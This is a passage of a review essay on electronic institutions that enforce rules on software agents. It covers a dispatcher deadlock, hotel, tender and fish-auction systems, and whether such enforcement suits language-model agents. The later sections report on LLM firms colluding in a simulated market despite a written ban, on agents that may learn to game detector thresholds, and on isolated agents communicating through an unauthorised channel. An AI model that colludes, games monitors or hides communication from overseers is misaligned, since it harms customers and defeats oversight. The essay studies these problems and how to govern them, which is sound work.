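| Most scenes stalled at once | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Mean scene time | 30 s | 61 s | 197 s |
| Most user agents active at once | 2 | 10 | 5 |

A scene is stalled while it waits for an agent it has requested. Even a brief wait counts, so two stalled scenes under the low load are no cause for concern. There was usually only one correction scene at a time, and it took about as long as the expert and author needed for their work. Under the high load, the mean time doubled because up to two other scenes waited while a busy expert attended to one.

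Under the critical load, the whole system locked after about twelve successful evaluations. Ten scenes were waiting. Five contained an expert who needed an author, and the other five contained only a carrier. Experts occupied all five user places, so the dispatcher could not start an author, and no expert would leave before an author had come. (The paper's table of results lists at most four active experts in this run, which conflicts with its description of the lock.)

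The locked scenes ended only when a 200-second timeout expired, and a correction that times out counts as failed. The mean of 197 seconds therefore mostly reflects the timeout setting, and the scenes would have lasted longer with a longer timeout.

Even without the lock, five user agents were too few for this load, and a queue was unavoidable. They could form at most two pairs of expert and author, and each correction took 22 to 30 seconds, so the system could finish at best one record every 11 to 15 seconds, while a new one arrived every 10. But with only a queue, two corrections would have been in progress at any moment, and during the lock there were none.

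The dispatcher did not recognise the problem because of the rule it used to decide whether a request could still succeed. For agents that come and go, and for a single type of agent, the rule amounts to

missing ≤ max(C) − present(C, S)

Here C is the type of agent and S is the scene that made the request. The rule subtracts only the agents of that type in S, on the assumption that all the others will eventually leave and free their places. In the locked run, a scene with an expert was missing one author. The right-hand side was 5 − 1 = 4, so the dispatcher kept waiting. But experts in four other scenes held the other four places, and each of those scenes was also waiting for an author.

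Ceballos and colleagues concluded that their condition was not enough when a scene needs several agents of the same type, and that the system should have reserved places for authors. Even one reserved place would probably have prevented this lock, because four experts could then have finished their scenes one after another.

No agent broke a rule during the deadlock. Middleware that enforces rules by refusing acts has no effect when no agent acts, and here every agent was waiting for another. The platform had no way to make an expert give up its place.

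One run is enough to show that such a lock can happen, but the experiment gives little evidence of how often locks would occur elsewhere. It is also weak evidence that the dispatcher helps, since the paper reports no comparable run without one.

### Hotels, public tenders and fish auctions

Published accounts of the Barcelona group's applications cover systems in daily use as well as prototypes and plans. The main cases differ in who took part and which software applied the rules.

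| System | Reported status | Participants | What applied the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel system, 2006 | In operation in 10 hotels | Hotel staff | A workflow engine |
| Hotel system, 2008 | In operation in 80 hotels | Hotel staff | A reduced form of electronic institution |
| Compranet | In operation, with all its functions since about 2002 | Mexican government bodies and their suppliers | The government's own procurement system |
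| MASFIT fish auctions, 2006 | User tests | Registered buyers and their agents | AMELI, connected to the auction houses' systems |
| Hospital and warehouse systems, 2008 | Planned | None yet | None yet |

The hotel system came from TCA, a software company in Monterrey, Mexico. *A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology* (Robles, Noriega and colleagues, 2006) lists ten hotels that used it, with 2,040 rooms in all. They range from a 110-room resort to the 322-room Karmina Palace in Manzanillo.

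A workflow engine ran scripts that set the order of steps. When an employee entered a supplier's price list, for example, the engine called a rule to check the data for consistency, then had the list written to the database. The agents were simple programs that stood between the engine and the forms, rules and databases. The middleware controlled who could log in and in which role, but the engine had, in the paper's words, "no control over what is said between agents". AMELI appears only in the design for a later version. The ten hotels are therefore evidence that agent-based workflow software can run a business, but they do not test an electronic institution.

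The later version came closer to one. Robles Pompa's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Intelligent Organizations* (2008), reported that the system was running in 80 hotels and affected the daily work of about 800 employees. He had helped to found TCA, so this is a company's account of its own product. An institutional agent now followed each conversation and allowed only valid messages. At check-in, the receptionist enters the arrival and departure dates, a business-rule agent checks them and returns the number of nights, and the system then offers a room and a price. The receptionist can save the reservation only after these steps.

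Robles Pompa reduced the Barcelona model to fit this work by removing lists, functions and the record of earlier values in a conversation. A designer using the reduced model would have to put the double auction's lowest-offer check in a business rule outside the institution. A hotel reception rarely needs such a rule. Its staff also have little reason to send forged messages, and the agents that represented them came from TCA.

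Noriega (2006), in *Fencing the Open Fields*, gives Compranet as an example of an electronic institution in use. Mexican law requires federal ministries and state-owned companies, including the oil company Pemex, to use it for all their purchases and construction contracts. A buying office publishes a call for bids, and suppliers pay for the detailed conditions. If one supplier asks for a clarification, all receive the answer. The system enforces deadlines, keeps bids secret until the award and stores copies of the documents for auditors and appeals. A purchase takes one to three months.

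Compranet shows that software can apply common rules to parties with opposing interests on a national scale. Its prototype dates from 1995, nine years before the AMELI paper, and Noriega describes its users as suppliers and government offices, without mentioning autonomous bidding programs. The law and government auditors also supported it, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to the software. A system like this can keep bids sealed, but it cannot stop suppliers from agreeing on prices beforehand.

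MASFIT is closest to the original idea of a fish market for software agents. It was a joint project of the auction-technology firm AUTEC, the Catalan government's fisheries office and the fish markets of three ports. Remote buyers and their agents would bid in several ports at once, against people in the hall and under the same rules. According to Noriega, a working system was in user tests in 2006, and its commercial launch depended on AUTEC's business model.

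The auction houses kept their existing systems and connected them to the institution. Each house sends it news of lots and rounds, and the institution returns the agents' bids. Human buyers must sign a contract, provide guarantees and register with each house separately before their agents may bid there. A buyer agent gives instructions to a simpler agent, which places the bids.

Arcos and colleagues state that MASFIT guarantees buyer agents the same information and bidding opportunities as the people in the hall. But the price falls four times a second, so a bid that takes half a second to arrive is two price steps late, and someone in the hall may already have pressed the button. Enforcing the same rules for everyone cannot remove this disadvantage, which depends on connection speed and where the agent runs.

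Ceballos and colleagues add that developers had used the Barcelona framework for supply-chain organisations, hospital management, policy modelling and simulations of life at archaeological sites. They don't say which of these were in regular use. Robles Pompa had scheduled the conversion of TCA's own hospital system in 2008 but had not carried it out.

### Speed, scale and programming effort

There do not appear to be any published measurements of the delay that AMELI, S-Moise+, the Moise boards or JaCaMo's organisation layer adds to an agent's request, or of how many agents each can handle. A rough count is possible for AMELI. In the seven-step exchange that followed BIGWire's demand, a message to k agents requires at least

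2k + 4

messages: one request, one "agree", one to the scene manager, k to the recipients' governors, k from those governors to their agents, and one report of success. Sent directly, it would need k. For 20 recipients this means at least 44 messages instead of 20, and for a single recipient at least 6 instead of 1. The count says nothing about time, because messages between components on one machine are much faster than messages over a network.

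Performance also depends on the underlying platform. AMELI can use JADE, a general agent platform, to carry its messages. *A Performance Evaluation of Three Multiagent Platforms*, by Alberola, Such and colleagues, reports that earlier tests of such platforms found poor performance and scalability, and tries to trace the causes to design decisions. Its own tests covered only the platforms, not the rule-enforcing software that runs on them, so they suggest a possible bottleneck but don't show that AMELI suffered from it.

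de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*, describe a conversion of AMELI to run over a peer-to-peer network, in which many machines share the work. This should help with large numbers of agents, but a new architecture is no substitute for a measurement of its capacity.

The dispatcher experiment could not have detected a delay of a few milliseconds per message, because it measured waiting times of many seconds, mostly due to the simulated thinking time of experts and authors. The hotels give some idea of scale, since about 800 people used the reduced institution there, at the speed at which people fill in forms. Robles Pompa says that it responded as quickly as a desktop program but gives no times.

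There also appears to be no controlled study in which programmers built the same system with and without one of these platforms. Arcos and colleagues write that their tools shorten development because the infrastructure already exists and only the agents need programming. Boissier and colleagues also expect that stating rules at the level of the organisation can significantly reduce developers' work. Both claims are reasonable, but they come from the people who built the tools.

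Robles Pompa collected opinions from the ten engineers who developed the hotel system and from its users. He lists the advantages and drawbacks they gave without saying how many people held each view. One advantage was that one person could design a form while another wrote the business rules, and neither needed to know the other's work. However, somebody had to keep the collections of forms and rules consistent, and the system's designer needed deeper knowledge of all its parts.

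### Tests with agents that try to cheat

In their AMELI paper, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) observed that researchers had so far relied on "well-behaved agents immersed in reliable infrastructures". AMELI was meant for agents that might misbehave, but nobody appears to have published a test in which independent programmers tried to get round the rules of AMELI, Moise or JaCaMo.

The trading tournament in Lausanne came closest to testing enforcement against agents that try to get around the rules, because students wrote the buyers. But students won by trading well and gained nothing from finding a loophole. In the simulations for adjusting penalties, cars and traders committed only the offences that the researchers had programmed into them.

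The lack of such tests matters least for AMELI's basic guarantee, although attackers could still look for bugs in the platform. They could also harm others by sending only permitted messages, or by sending no messages.

The dispatcher experiment accidentally revealed an attack of the second kind. A hostile user agent could accept the role of expert in a correction scene and then do nothing. Five such agents would fill all the places under the critical load, and every correction would time out. Because none of them would have sent a forbidden message, the platform would have nothing to refuse and the monitoring tool would show no inadmissible actions. An administrator could notice the pattern from the scenes that timed out, but the platform could not terminate the agents.

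A test with hostile agents would also have shown how well the institutions identify the people behind such agents. MASFIT's contracts and guarantees would make it easier to hold a troublesome buyer responsible.

### Why so few organisations adopted them

JaCaMo stayed mainly in research and teaching, and the Barcelona tools reached businesses through a few projects with partners close to the research group. In 2010 Ceballos and colleagues wrote that there were very few published references to the underlying technology and that authors seldom discussed its limitations. An engineer outside the field would have had little independent information for deciding whether to use it.

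The lack of systems open to outsiders' agents is probably the best explanation for limited uptake. The strongest argument for external enforcement was that nobody could inspect a stranger's agent. But TCA supplied the agents in its hotels, and Ceballos's team wrote those in the audit. MASFIT came nearest to an open market, but admitted only registered buyers. AUTEC also offered them complete agents with adjustable settings, so many bidders might have run the same firm's software. An operator who writes all the agents can put the checks inside them, as the methods for single-team systems did.

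The causation could also run the other way. Owners may have held back their trading programs because there were few safe markets to send them to. MASFIT was built for such programs, but it doesn't settle the question, because in 2006 the obstacle to its launch was commercial.

Ordinary software also handled much of this enforcement. Access control restricts who may perform which operation on which data, and a workflow engine sets the order of the steps. Together they can enforce a credit limit, keep a bid secret or prevent a receptionist from saving an incomplete reservation. AMELI adds detailed control over conversations between agents and a record of their obligations. The first hotel system ran without that control, and Compranet enforced deadlines and secrecy with its own software.

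Even in the later hotel system, Robles Pompa advised designers to keep complexity in the business rules where possible and to reserve the institution for events such as a key press or a completed field. The benefits he listed included cheaper maintenance, central hosting and faster screens, but not preventing agents from breaking rules. He did find the standard workflow tools of the time cumbersome for software as interactive as a hotel check-in, so conventional products were not always the easier choice. But he was objecting to the work of programming screens, which another company could have made easier without an electronic institution. The evidence that conventional software displaced these systems is indirect, because it comes from what the operators built rather than from a recorded choice between two products.

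Specification effort may also have been an obstacle, but the evidence is mixed. The hotel application needed nearly 3,000 business rules and 615 scripts to coordinate its agents. Only 25 of the scripts were complex, and 400 were very simple ones for reports and scheduled processes. Any hotel system would have needed most of the business rules, and TCA could reuse a large stock of existing code. Robles Pompa dropped parts of the Barcelona model, which suggests that the full version required more specification than his application needed.

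Processes that follow one person or one record through many steps were harder to specify. Ceballos and colleagues had to add four protocols, for logging in, requesting agents, answering invitations and logging out, before their audit could call in missing participants. They also wrote that agents active in several scenes at once are rather complex to program. Robles Pompa wrote that eight years had passed since the first ideas for the hotel project. Those years included research and the renewal of an old product, and no second team built the same system by conventional means, so it is impossible to tell how much of the time was due to using an institution.

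## Whether these designs carry over to language-model agents

The older platforms seldom had strangers' programs to govern, but agents built on large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) may now provide them. A developer turns such a model into an agent by giving it a goal, a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Governance by Design* (Ruan 2026) describes OpenClaw, an ecosystem of such agents with more than two million monthly users, and Moltbook, a social network with over 770,000 registered agents. The agents' owners launch them independently, and no central operator assigns their work.

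### The argument for a precedent

In 1997, Noriega wanted to regulate traders whose workings nobody could inspect. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) calls a language model a black box because its knowledge lies in billions of connection weights. It has no list of plans for its owner to read, as a Jason agent does. If external rules suited Noriega's traders, they should suit language-model agents even better.

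Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, add that training may not determine how an agent behaves in use. In one experiment they cite, a game-playing agent trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to head right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a capable agent may disregard instructions that obstruct its goal, and that agents that behave acceptably alone may drift into harmful coordination in groups. They therefore propose subjecting agents to monitoring, explicit rules and sanctions.

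The argument depends on five premises:

- The enforcer sees every act that matters.
- It can check each act against a rule.
- Somebody can write the rules in advance.
- The enforcer can recognise violations reliably.
- Sanctions change what the agents do.

### Whether the enforcer sees every act

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement, Copperhollow, where agents draw water and mine, haul and deposit ore. Every attempted act passes through the enforcer, a ledger that checks it against the state of the simulated world and either accepts it or refuses it with a machine-readable reason. Only accepted acts enter the settlement's history.

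The researchers wanted to know which reliable behaviour came from the agents and which from the ledger. They named five properties in advance: the settlement has a single accepted history; the ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a reason; an agent's duties can be reconstructed from the ledger alone; the ledger never accepts the same work twice; and it never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

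They then kept the ledger fixed and interfered with the agents, which were originally conventional programs with stored beliefs.

| Change to the agents | What the agents did | What the ledger did |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the filter on what they remember | Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run | Received no invalid attempts |
| Stopped them in mid-task and started new sessions | Resumed accepted work 20 simulated minutes after the stop | Supplied their duties again and accepted no work twice |
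| Replaced them with a language model, deepseek-v4-flash | Made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, none of them false | Accepted no work twice |
| Gave them a false report about goods that did not exist | Made about 900 useless attempts per run if they trusted the source, and none if they distrusted it | Refused all 5,455 attempts |

All five properties held in every run. Marsden and colleagues anticipate the objection that they designed the ledger to have these properties, and reply that engineers design databases to stay consistent but still test them under load. The comparison is fair for refusals, since the ledger faced thousands of invalid attempts. It is weaker for false completion claims, because the agents made none and the ledger never had to reject one.

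The study used one language model, with three runs in each situation, and no agent had a reason to bypass the ledger. It supports the claim that if every act passes through a checkpoint, the checkpoint's guarantees do not depend on which agent is acting.

Copperhollow meets that condition because its agents have no other way to affect the settlement. Outside a simulation, the condition can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a July test had communicated through an unauthorised channel. An enforcer on the official channel has no effect on such messages.

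Open networks may not have an official channel. OpenClaw agents run on their owners' machines and share only protocols, so an institution has no single place to put its governors. Ruan compared the ecosystem with 64 functions he derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of how societies hold together, and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. That figure depends heavily on his framework, but the agents would lack a common checkpoint under any framework.

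Rules are easier to enforce when agents act through physical equipment, because whoever controls the equipment can block an action without controlling what the agents say. The auction house has a similar advantage because it holds the fish. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a check between an agent's decision and a building's machinery, which would stop any command that breaks the rules. The check would rely on a computer model of the building, which may be wrong, so Ghoroghi also wants declared error margins and a way to appeal. He has not tested the proposal.

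### Free text and general tools

AMELI can reject BIGWire's demand for 0 units because the demand has a fixed form. Language-model agents usually communicate in ordinary language. Bădică and colleagues consider it more flexible, but also open to misreadings that formal languages were meant to prevent.

Both main experiments avoid the difficulty by requiring agents to submit their actions in a fixed format. In Copperhollow, the language model had to return a structured data object. Replies that did not fit the format averaged between 0.7 and 3.7 per run, and the software reported them without trying to repair them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, ran a simulated market in which each agent had to return production quantities in a set format. If the format was wrong or the total exceeded the firm's capacity, the software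 asked again. The agents also wrote themselves free-text plans, but the enforcer used only market data. A model can therefore reason in free text as long as it submits its final action in the required format.

General tools make types less informative. "Pay this supplier 180 euros" and "run this program" are both well-formed requests, but the second could do almost anything the computer allows. The enforcer can confirm that the agent may run programs without knowing what this one will do. A designer could replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as a payment function with a limit, but this would sacrifice the flexibility people use these agents for.

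Checking acts one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several acts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a warning that disclosures by different agents, each harmless alone, can together reveal something that a policy protects. AMELI's stored conversation history could help, but only with combinations that the designer anticipated.

An enforcer can modify an action as well as allow or refuse it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a policy check for robots with four possible outputs. The check draws on earlier formal work on monitors that allow, modify or deny an action. It could, for example, let a robot proceed at a lower speed. AMELI, by contrast, responds to a faulty bid only by returning it.

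### Writing the rules in advance

The market experiment shows that designers can write usable rules and how much work this takes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote each norm in six parts: who it covers, whether the act is obligatory, permitted or prohibited, the act itself, its object, the conditions under which the norm applies, and what happens if it is broken. Their central norm obliges every firm to choose its quantities independently. If a detector finds evidence of collusion, the firm's status changes from "active" to "warning".

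The norm is about firms' independence, but the detector measures things such as how concentrated production is. In the environment models' terms, a pattern of concentration counts as collusion. The designers could choose the patterns because economic theory predicts how independent firms in this market would behave, whereas a rule against misleading a customer has no comparable benchmark. Even with this benchmark, they needed preliminary runs to compare candidate institutions, a second family of models to check the best ones, and further trials of fines and credits before fixing the settings.

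Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) object in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* that somebody has to translate each norm into logic by hand, which has limited the older logic-based approach to simplified environments. An agent with an open-ended task will also meet more situations that the designer did not foresee. AMELI blocks any action the designer left out, which for a general assistant could include most of the useful things it does.

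Designers may also have to revise rules later. Ghoroghi proposes two levels of rules for buildings. The higher rules would be hard to amend and would govern how the parties change the lower ones, such as tariffs and temperature limits. His reason is that a rule fitted to the past climate may permit failures as the climate changes. Electronic institutions could already represent rules about changing rules, as he acknowledges, but there was no theory of which rules should be hard to change.

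Language-model agents can at least run under interchangeable specifications. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) turns seven historical forms of government, including Tang China and the United States federal system, into specifications for the same software. Only the specification changes from one government to the next, much as AMELI could load a different institution from a new file. The experiment measures how often the agents complete tasks, which helps compare ways of organising work but doesn't show whether agents obey the rules.

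### Recognising a violation

Checking a credit limit only requires comparing two numbers, but norms about conduct need interpretation, which language models might provide. Chowdhury and colleagues tested five models that accept text and images: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and LLaMa-4 Maverick.

The test covered five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. Each norm had six short stories, in which somebody obeyed with or without praise, broke the norm with or without a reprimand, or scolded bystanders for failing to react to a violation. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and drew a comic strip for each. The models answered eight questions per story, for example whether anyone had broken the norm. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers, and outside evaluators who checked two of the norms gave almost the same answers.

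| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy on text | 95.3% |
| Average accuracy on comic strips | 83.6% |
| Best model, GPT-4o | 98.8% on text, 92.5% on comics |
| Weakest model, LLaMa-4 Maverick | 92% on text, 76.7% on comics |
| Median for stories of violation | 95.8% |
| Median for stories of obedience | 90.6% |
| Median for stories about punishing those who do not punish | 75% |

These scores are encouraging for simple stories, and newer models might do better. But the stories are about 100 words long, involve familiar norms and describe openly what people did, whereas a trading agent that breaks a rule has reason to make its conduct look ordinary. The models did worst on stories about punishing people who fail to punish others. An institution needs that kind of duty if its enforcers, like the editor Bob, may neglect their work.

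Accuracy also means less when violations are rare. Suppose one act in 100 breaks a rule and a detector is right 95% of the time on both lawful and unlawful acts. Among 10,000 acts, it would find 95 of the 100 violations but also flag 495 of the 9,900 lawful acts, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. In Chowdhury's stories, by contrast, four of the six variants contained a violation. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) notes that violations are also hard for models to detect, even after training on large amounts of data, because they are infrequent and varied.

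An institution's procedures can also lead it to blame the wrong party. In another part of the Copperhollow study, saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night and a tribunal later decided who or what had caused the collapse. These agents were all conventional programs. One rule kept the previous reading beside each warning sign, so the tribunal could recognise a sudden change and examine the rock closely. Without the rule, the tribunal blamed an innocent agent in 44 of 107 cases of sabotage and identified sabotage in 35. With the rule, it blamed an innocent agent in 4 and identified sabotage in 75. The other 28 cases stayed unexplained either way.

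Marsden and colleagues then made the physical traces unreadable. A tribunal that could still consult the agents' beliefs blamed innocent agents in 60 of 102 cases, while one without access to those beliefs left all 102 unexplained. Beliefs did help when they contained relevant information, as adding a truthful eyewitness produced 16 more correct identifications. An institution that punishes agents should therefore be able to return no verdict. Ordinary monitoring may also miss false blame. When the researchers corrupted the record of earlier readings, false blame rose about tenfold, yet results improved on a routine check of whether verdicts had sufficient grounds.

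Agents might report one another, as in Lopes Cardoso's contracts. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents in competitive settings, where a reported agent may be removed and earn nothing more. Its simplest mechanism removes any agent that another reports. In a zero-sum contest, this gives agents a reason to report innocent rivals, and the paper also explores more robust mechanisms. The paper assumes a perfect judge of whether an agent has broken a norm, but a real institution would have to build that judge.

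### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions change the behaviour of language-model agents. They used a Cournot market, a model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms made the same two products. One firm's costs were 40 dollars per unit for the first product and 50 for the second, and its rival's costs were the reverse. Each firm could make at most 100 units per round.

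The firms could not send each other messages. Each saw up to 30 earlier rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept notes for later rounds. They could still coordinate by each concentrating on a different product, because the quantities were visible. Monitoring every act is therefore not enough to prevent collusion, since permitted acts can serve as signals.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each other, which made six configurations. The researchers ran each configuration 15 times under three regimes, or 90 runs per regime:

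- In the ungoverned regime, the agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit.
- In the "constitutional" regime, the instructions also prohibited collusion, market division and artificially low output, but nothing happened to violators.
- In the institutional regime, software outside the agents monitored the market and imposed penalties.

The institution's rules formed a governance graph. Its main path led from "active" through "warning" and "fined" to "suspended", with routes back to good standing. A detector called the Oracle, a program with no language model, checked for four patterns: both firms changing output together, quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A second program, the Controller, could make only the moves declared in the graph, and it logged each one.

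Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two clean rounds earned a credit, which could lower the rate of a fine. The institution changed the firms' chosen quantities only during suspension, so it relied mainly on sanctioning.

The researchers compared each run with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own quantities. They assigned a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more concentrated and specialised production was than in that equilibrium.

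| | Ungoverned | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini pair | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast pair | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash pair | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier, mixed pairs | 2.93 to 3.60 | 2.73 to 3.47 | 1.60 to 1.93 |
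| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the tier in all six configurations. With each configuration counted as one observation, a result this consistent would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the institution had no effect. The written ban made little difference on average, but the tier was lower with it for Grok-4 Fast and higher for GPT-5 Mini.

The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. Some firms did not respond to enforcement. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid 3,028 dollars in fines, faced a penalty rate of 100%, and had no clean rounds towards its recovery.

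The same inequality applies to these fines as to the dishonest fish seller, with the extra profit from collusion as the gain. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated, a product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity. If the firms divided the market perfectly, each would make 60 units of the product it could produce more cheaply and none of the other. The price would be 70 and each firm would earn 1,800 dollars per round, against about 1,444 in equilibrium. A 35% fine would be 630 dollars, so it would deter collusion if the detector caught more than 56% of such rounds. With a 100% fine, the detector would need to catch only about 20%.

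The same figures show a weakness in the measure of collusion. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in Lin's experiment often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Total output of each product would then be 85 units and its price 57.50 dollars, compared with about 73 units and 63.33 dollars in equilibrium. Buyers would pay less in the divided market, yet it would count as severe collusion under the tiers. The experiment shows that the institution made firms specialise less, but it is weaker evidence that the institution protected buyers. The lower profits don't show that it did, because fines caused some of the fall, and the pooled results don't include prices.

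The design also makes it hard to tell what changed the firms' behaviour. In the institutional regime, each firm received a notice every round with its status, its penalties and advice to "diversify across commodities", while the written ban gave no such feedback. A fairer comparison would add a regime with the notices but no fines. The detector and the tiers relied on the same measures, so a firm that learned to avoid the detector would also appear less collusive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

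They also note that the market had only two firms, which could not talk to each other, and that it had no contracts, private information, entry or exit. Without entry, the experiment could not show whether suspended firms would return under new names.

Fines worked in this market partly because the researchers had instructed every agent to maximise profit. In an open institution, each agent's owner writes its instructions, so finding an effective deterrent is again difficult. Ruan concedes that agents skilled in deception will treat institutions as constraints to get around, so he wants enforcement that does not depend on their goodwill.

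### What the new frameworks take from the old ones

Several recent works cite the older systems, but none of those discussed here appears to run AMELI, Moise or JaCaMo. They reuse ideas from these systems to very different extents. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), for example, cites electronic institutions as a theoretical foundation. The paper is about using policy filters to decide which agents should be notified of new entries in a shared knowledge base.

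| Work | What it reuses | What it only cites |
|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Machine-readable rules, run by separate software that can make only declared moves | AMELI's scenes, governors and typed messages |
| Pierucci and colleagues | The electronic institution as a model for governance graphs | ISLANDER, AMELI and Moise+ as software |
| Ghoroghi | The choice between blocking and sanctioning | The middleware of electronic institutions |
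| *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | A monitor that can allow, modify or deny an action | Electronic institutions |
| *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* | The distinction between count-as rules and rules of conduct | Scenes and permitted messages |

The governance graph resembles an AMELI scene, but its states represent a firm's legal standing and its arcs represent what the institution may do to the firm. A designer could combine the two, using scenes to refuse invalid bids and a governance graph to penalise buyers who never pay.

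Marsden and colleagues reached a similar design independently. They reviewed the literature only after finishing their experiments, and then placed their work in the tradition of electronic institutions and AMELI. The resemblance suggests that separating rules from agents is useful in its own right. Earlier researchers had mostly argued from the architecture that their guarantees did not depend on the agents, whereas Marsden and colleagues replaced the agents and measured the result.

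### Rules around the model or inside it

Ghoroghi and Pierucci and colleagues both think external rules are more important when agents are opaque. An institution can bind agents from many developers, while training shapes one model. Ghoroghi treats training and institutions as complementary, but adds that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone".

An opposing position is that language-model agents will mainly follow norms they have learned or read. Bădică and colleagues describe how developers already set an agent's role with a written profile and shape its behaviour by training on human feedback. Chowdhury and colleagues hope for robots that learn norms from interaction instead of receiving an explicit rule for every situation. *Agentifying Agentic AI* describes a similar idea, that a model will absorb social structures implicitly, but finds that the norms developers currently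 add by hand have only limited effect.

One clear advantage of training is that it still affects an agent's behavior where the enforcer cannot monitor it. An agent disposed to be honest may stay honest in a private channel or an unforeseen situation. An agent's dispositions also affect how well an institution runs. When two Copperhollow agents needed the same reserved resource, the conventional programs made about 40 refused attempts per run, while the language model made one to three and then stopped. The ledger blocked invalid acts in both cases but could not prevent the effort wasted on refused attempts.

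The failure of the written ban in the Cournot market is limited evidence against relying on instructions alone. The researchers tried only one text, on agents that were also instructed to maximise profit, and they did not test training. They point out that their "constitutional" regime differs from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles.

Instructions also have a drawback when rules change. Bădică and colleagues explain that a fact stated in a prompt affects only the current session, and that a lasting change requires costly retraining. An institution can change a credit limit in one place, and every later bid has to comply. But to influence the agents' choices, it must also tell them the new limit, as the market institution did when it put each firm's status into that firm's instructions every round.

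Whether external rules or the model's training matters more will depend on the kind of act. Payments, database entries and commands to machines can pass through a checkpoint in a fixed form, so external rules can block forbidden ones however the agent was trained. But an agent can persuade a customer, write a program or hint to a competitor in more ways than anyone can list beforehand. For these acts, an institution has to rely on fallible detection and penalties, and much will depend on what the model has learned to do when no rule applies.
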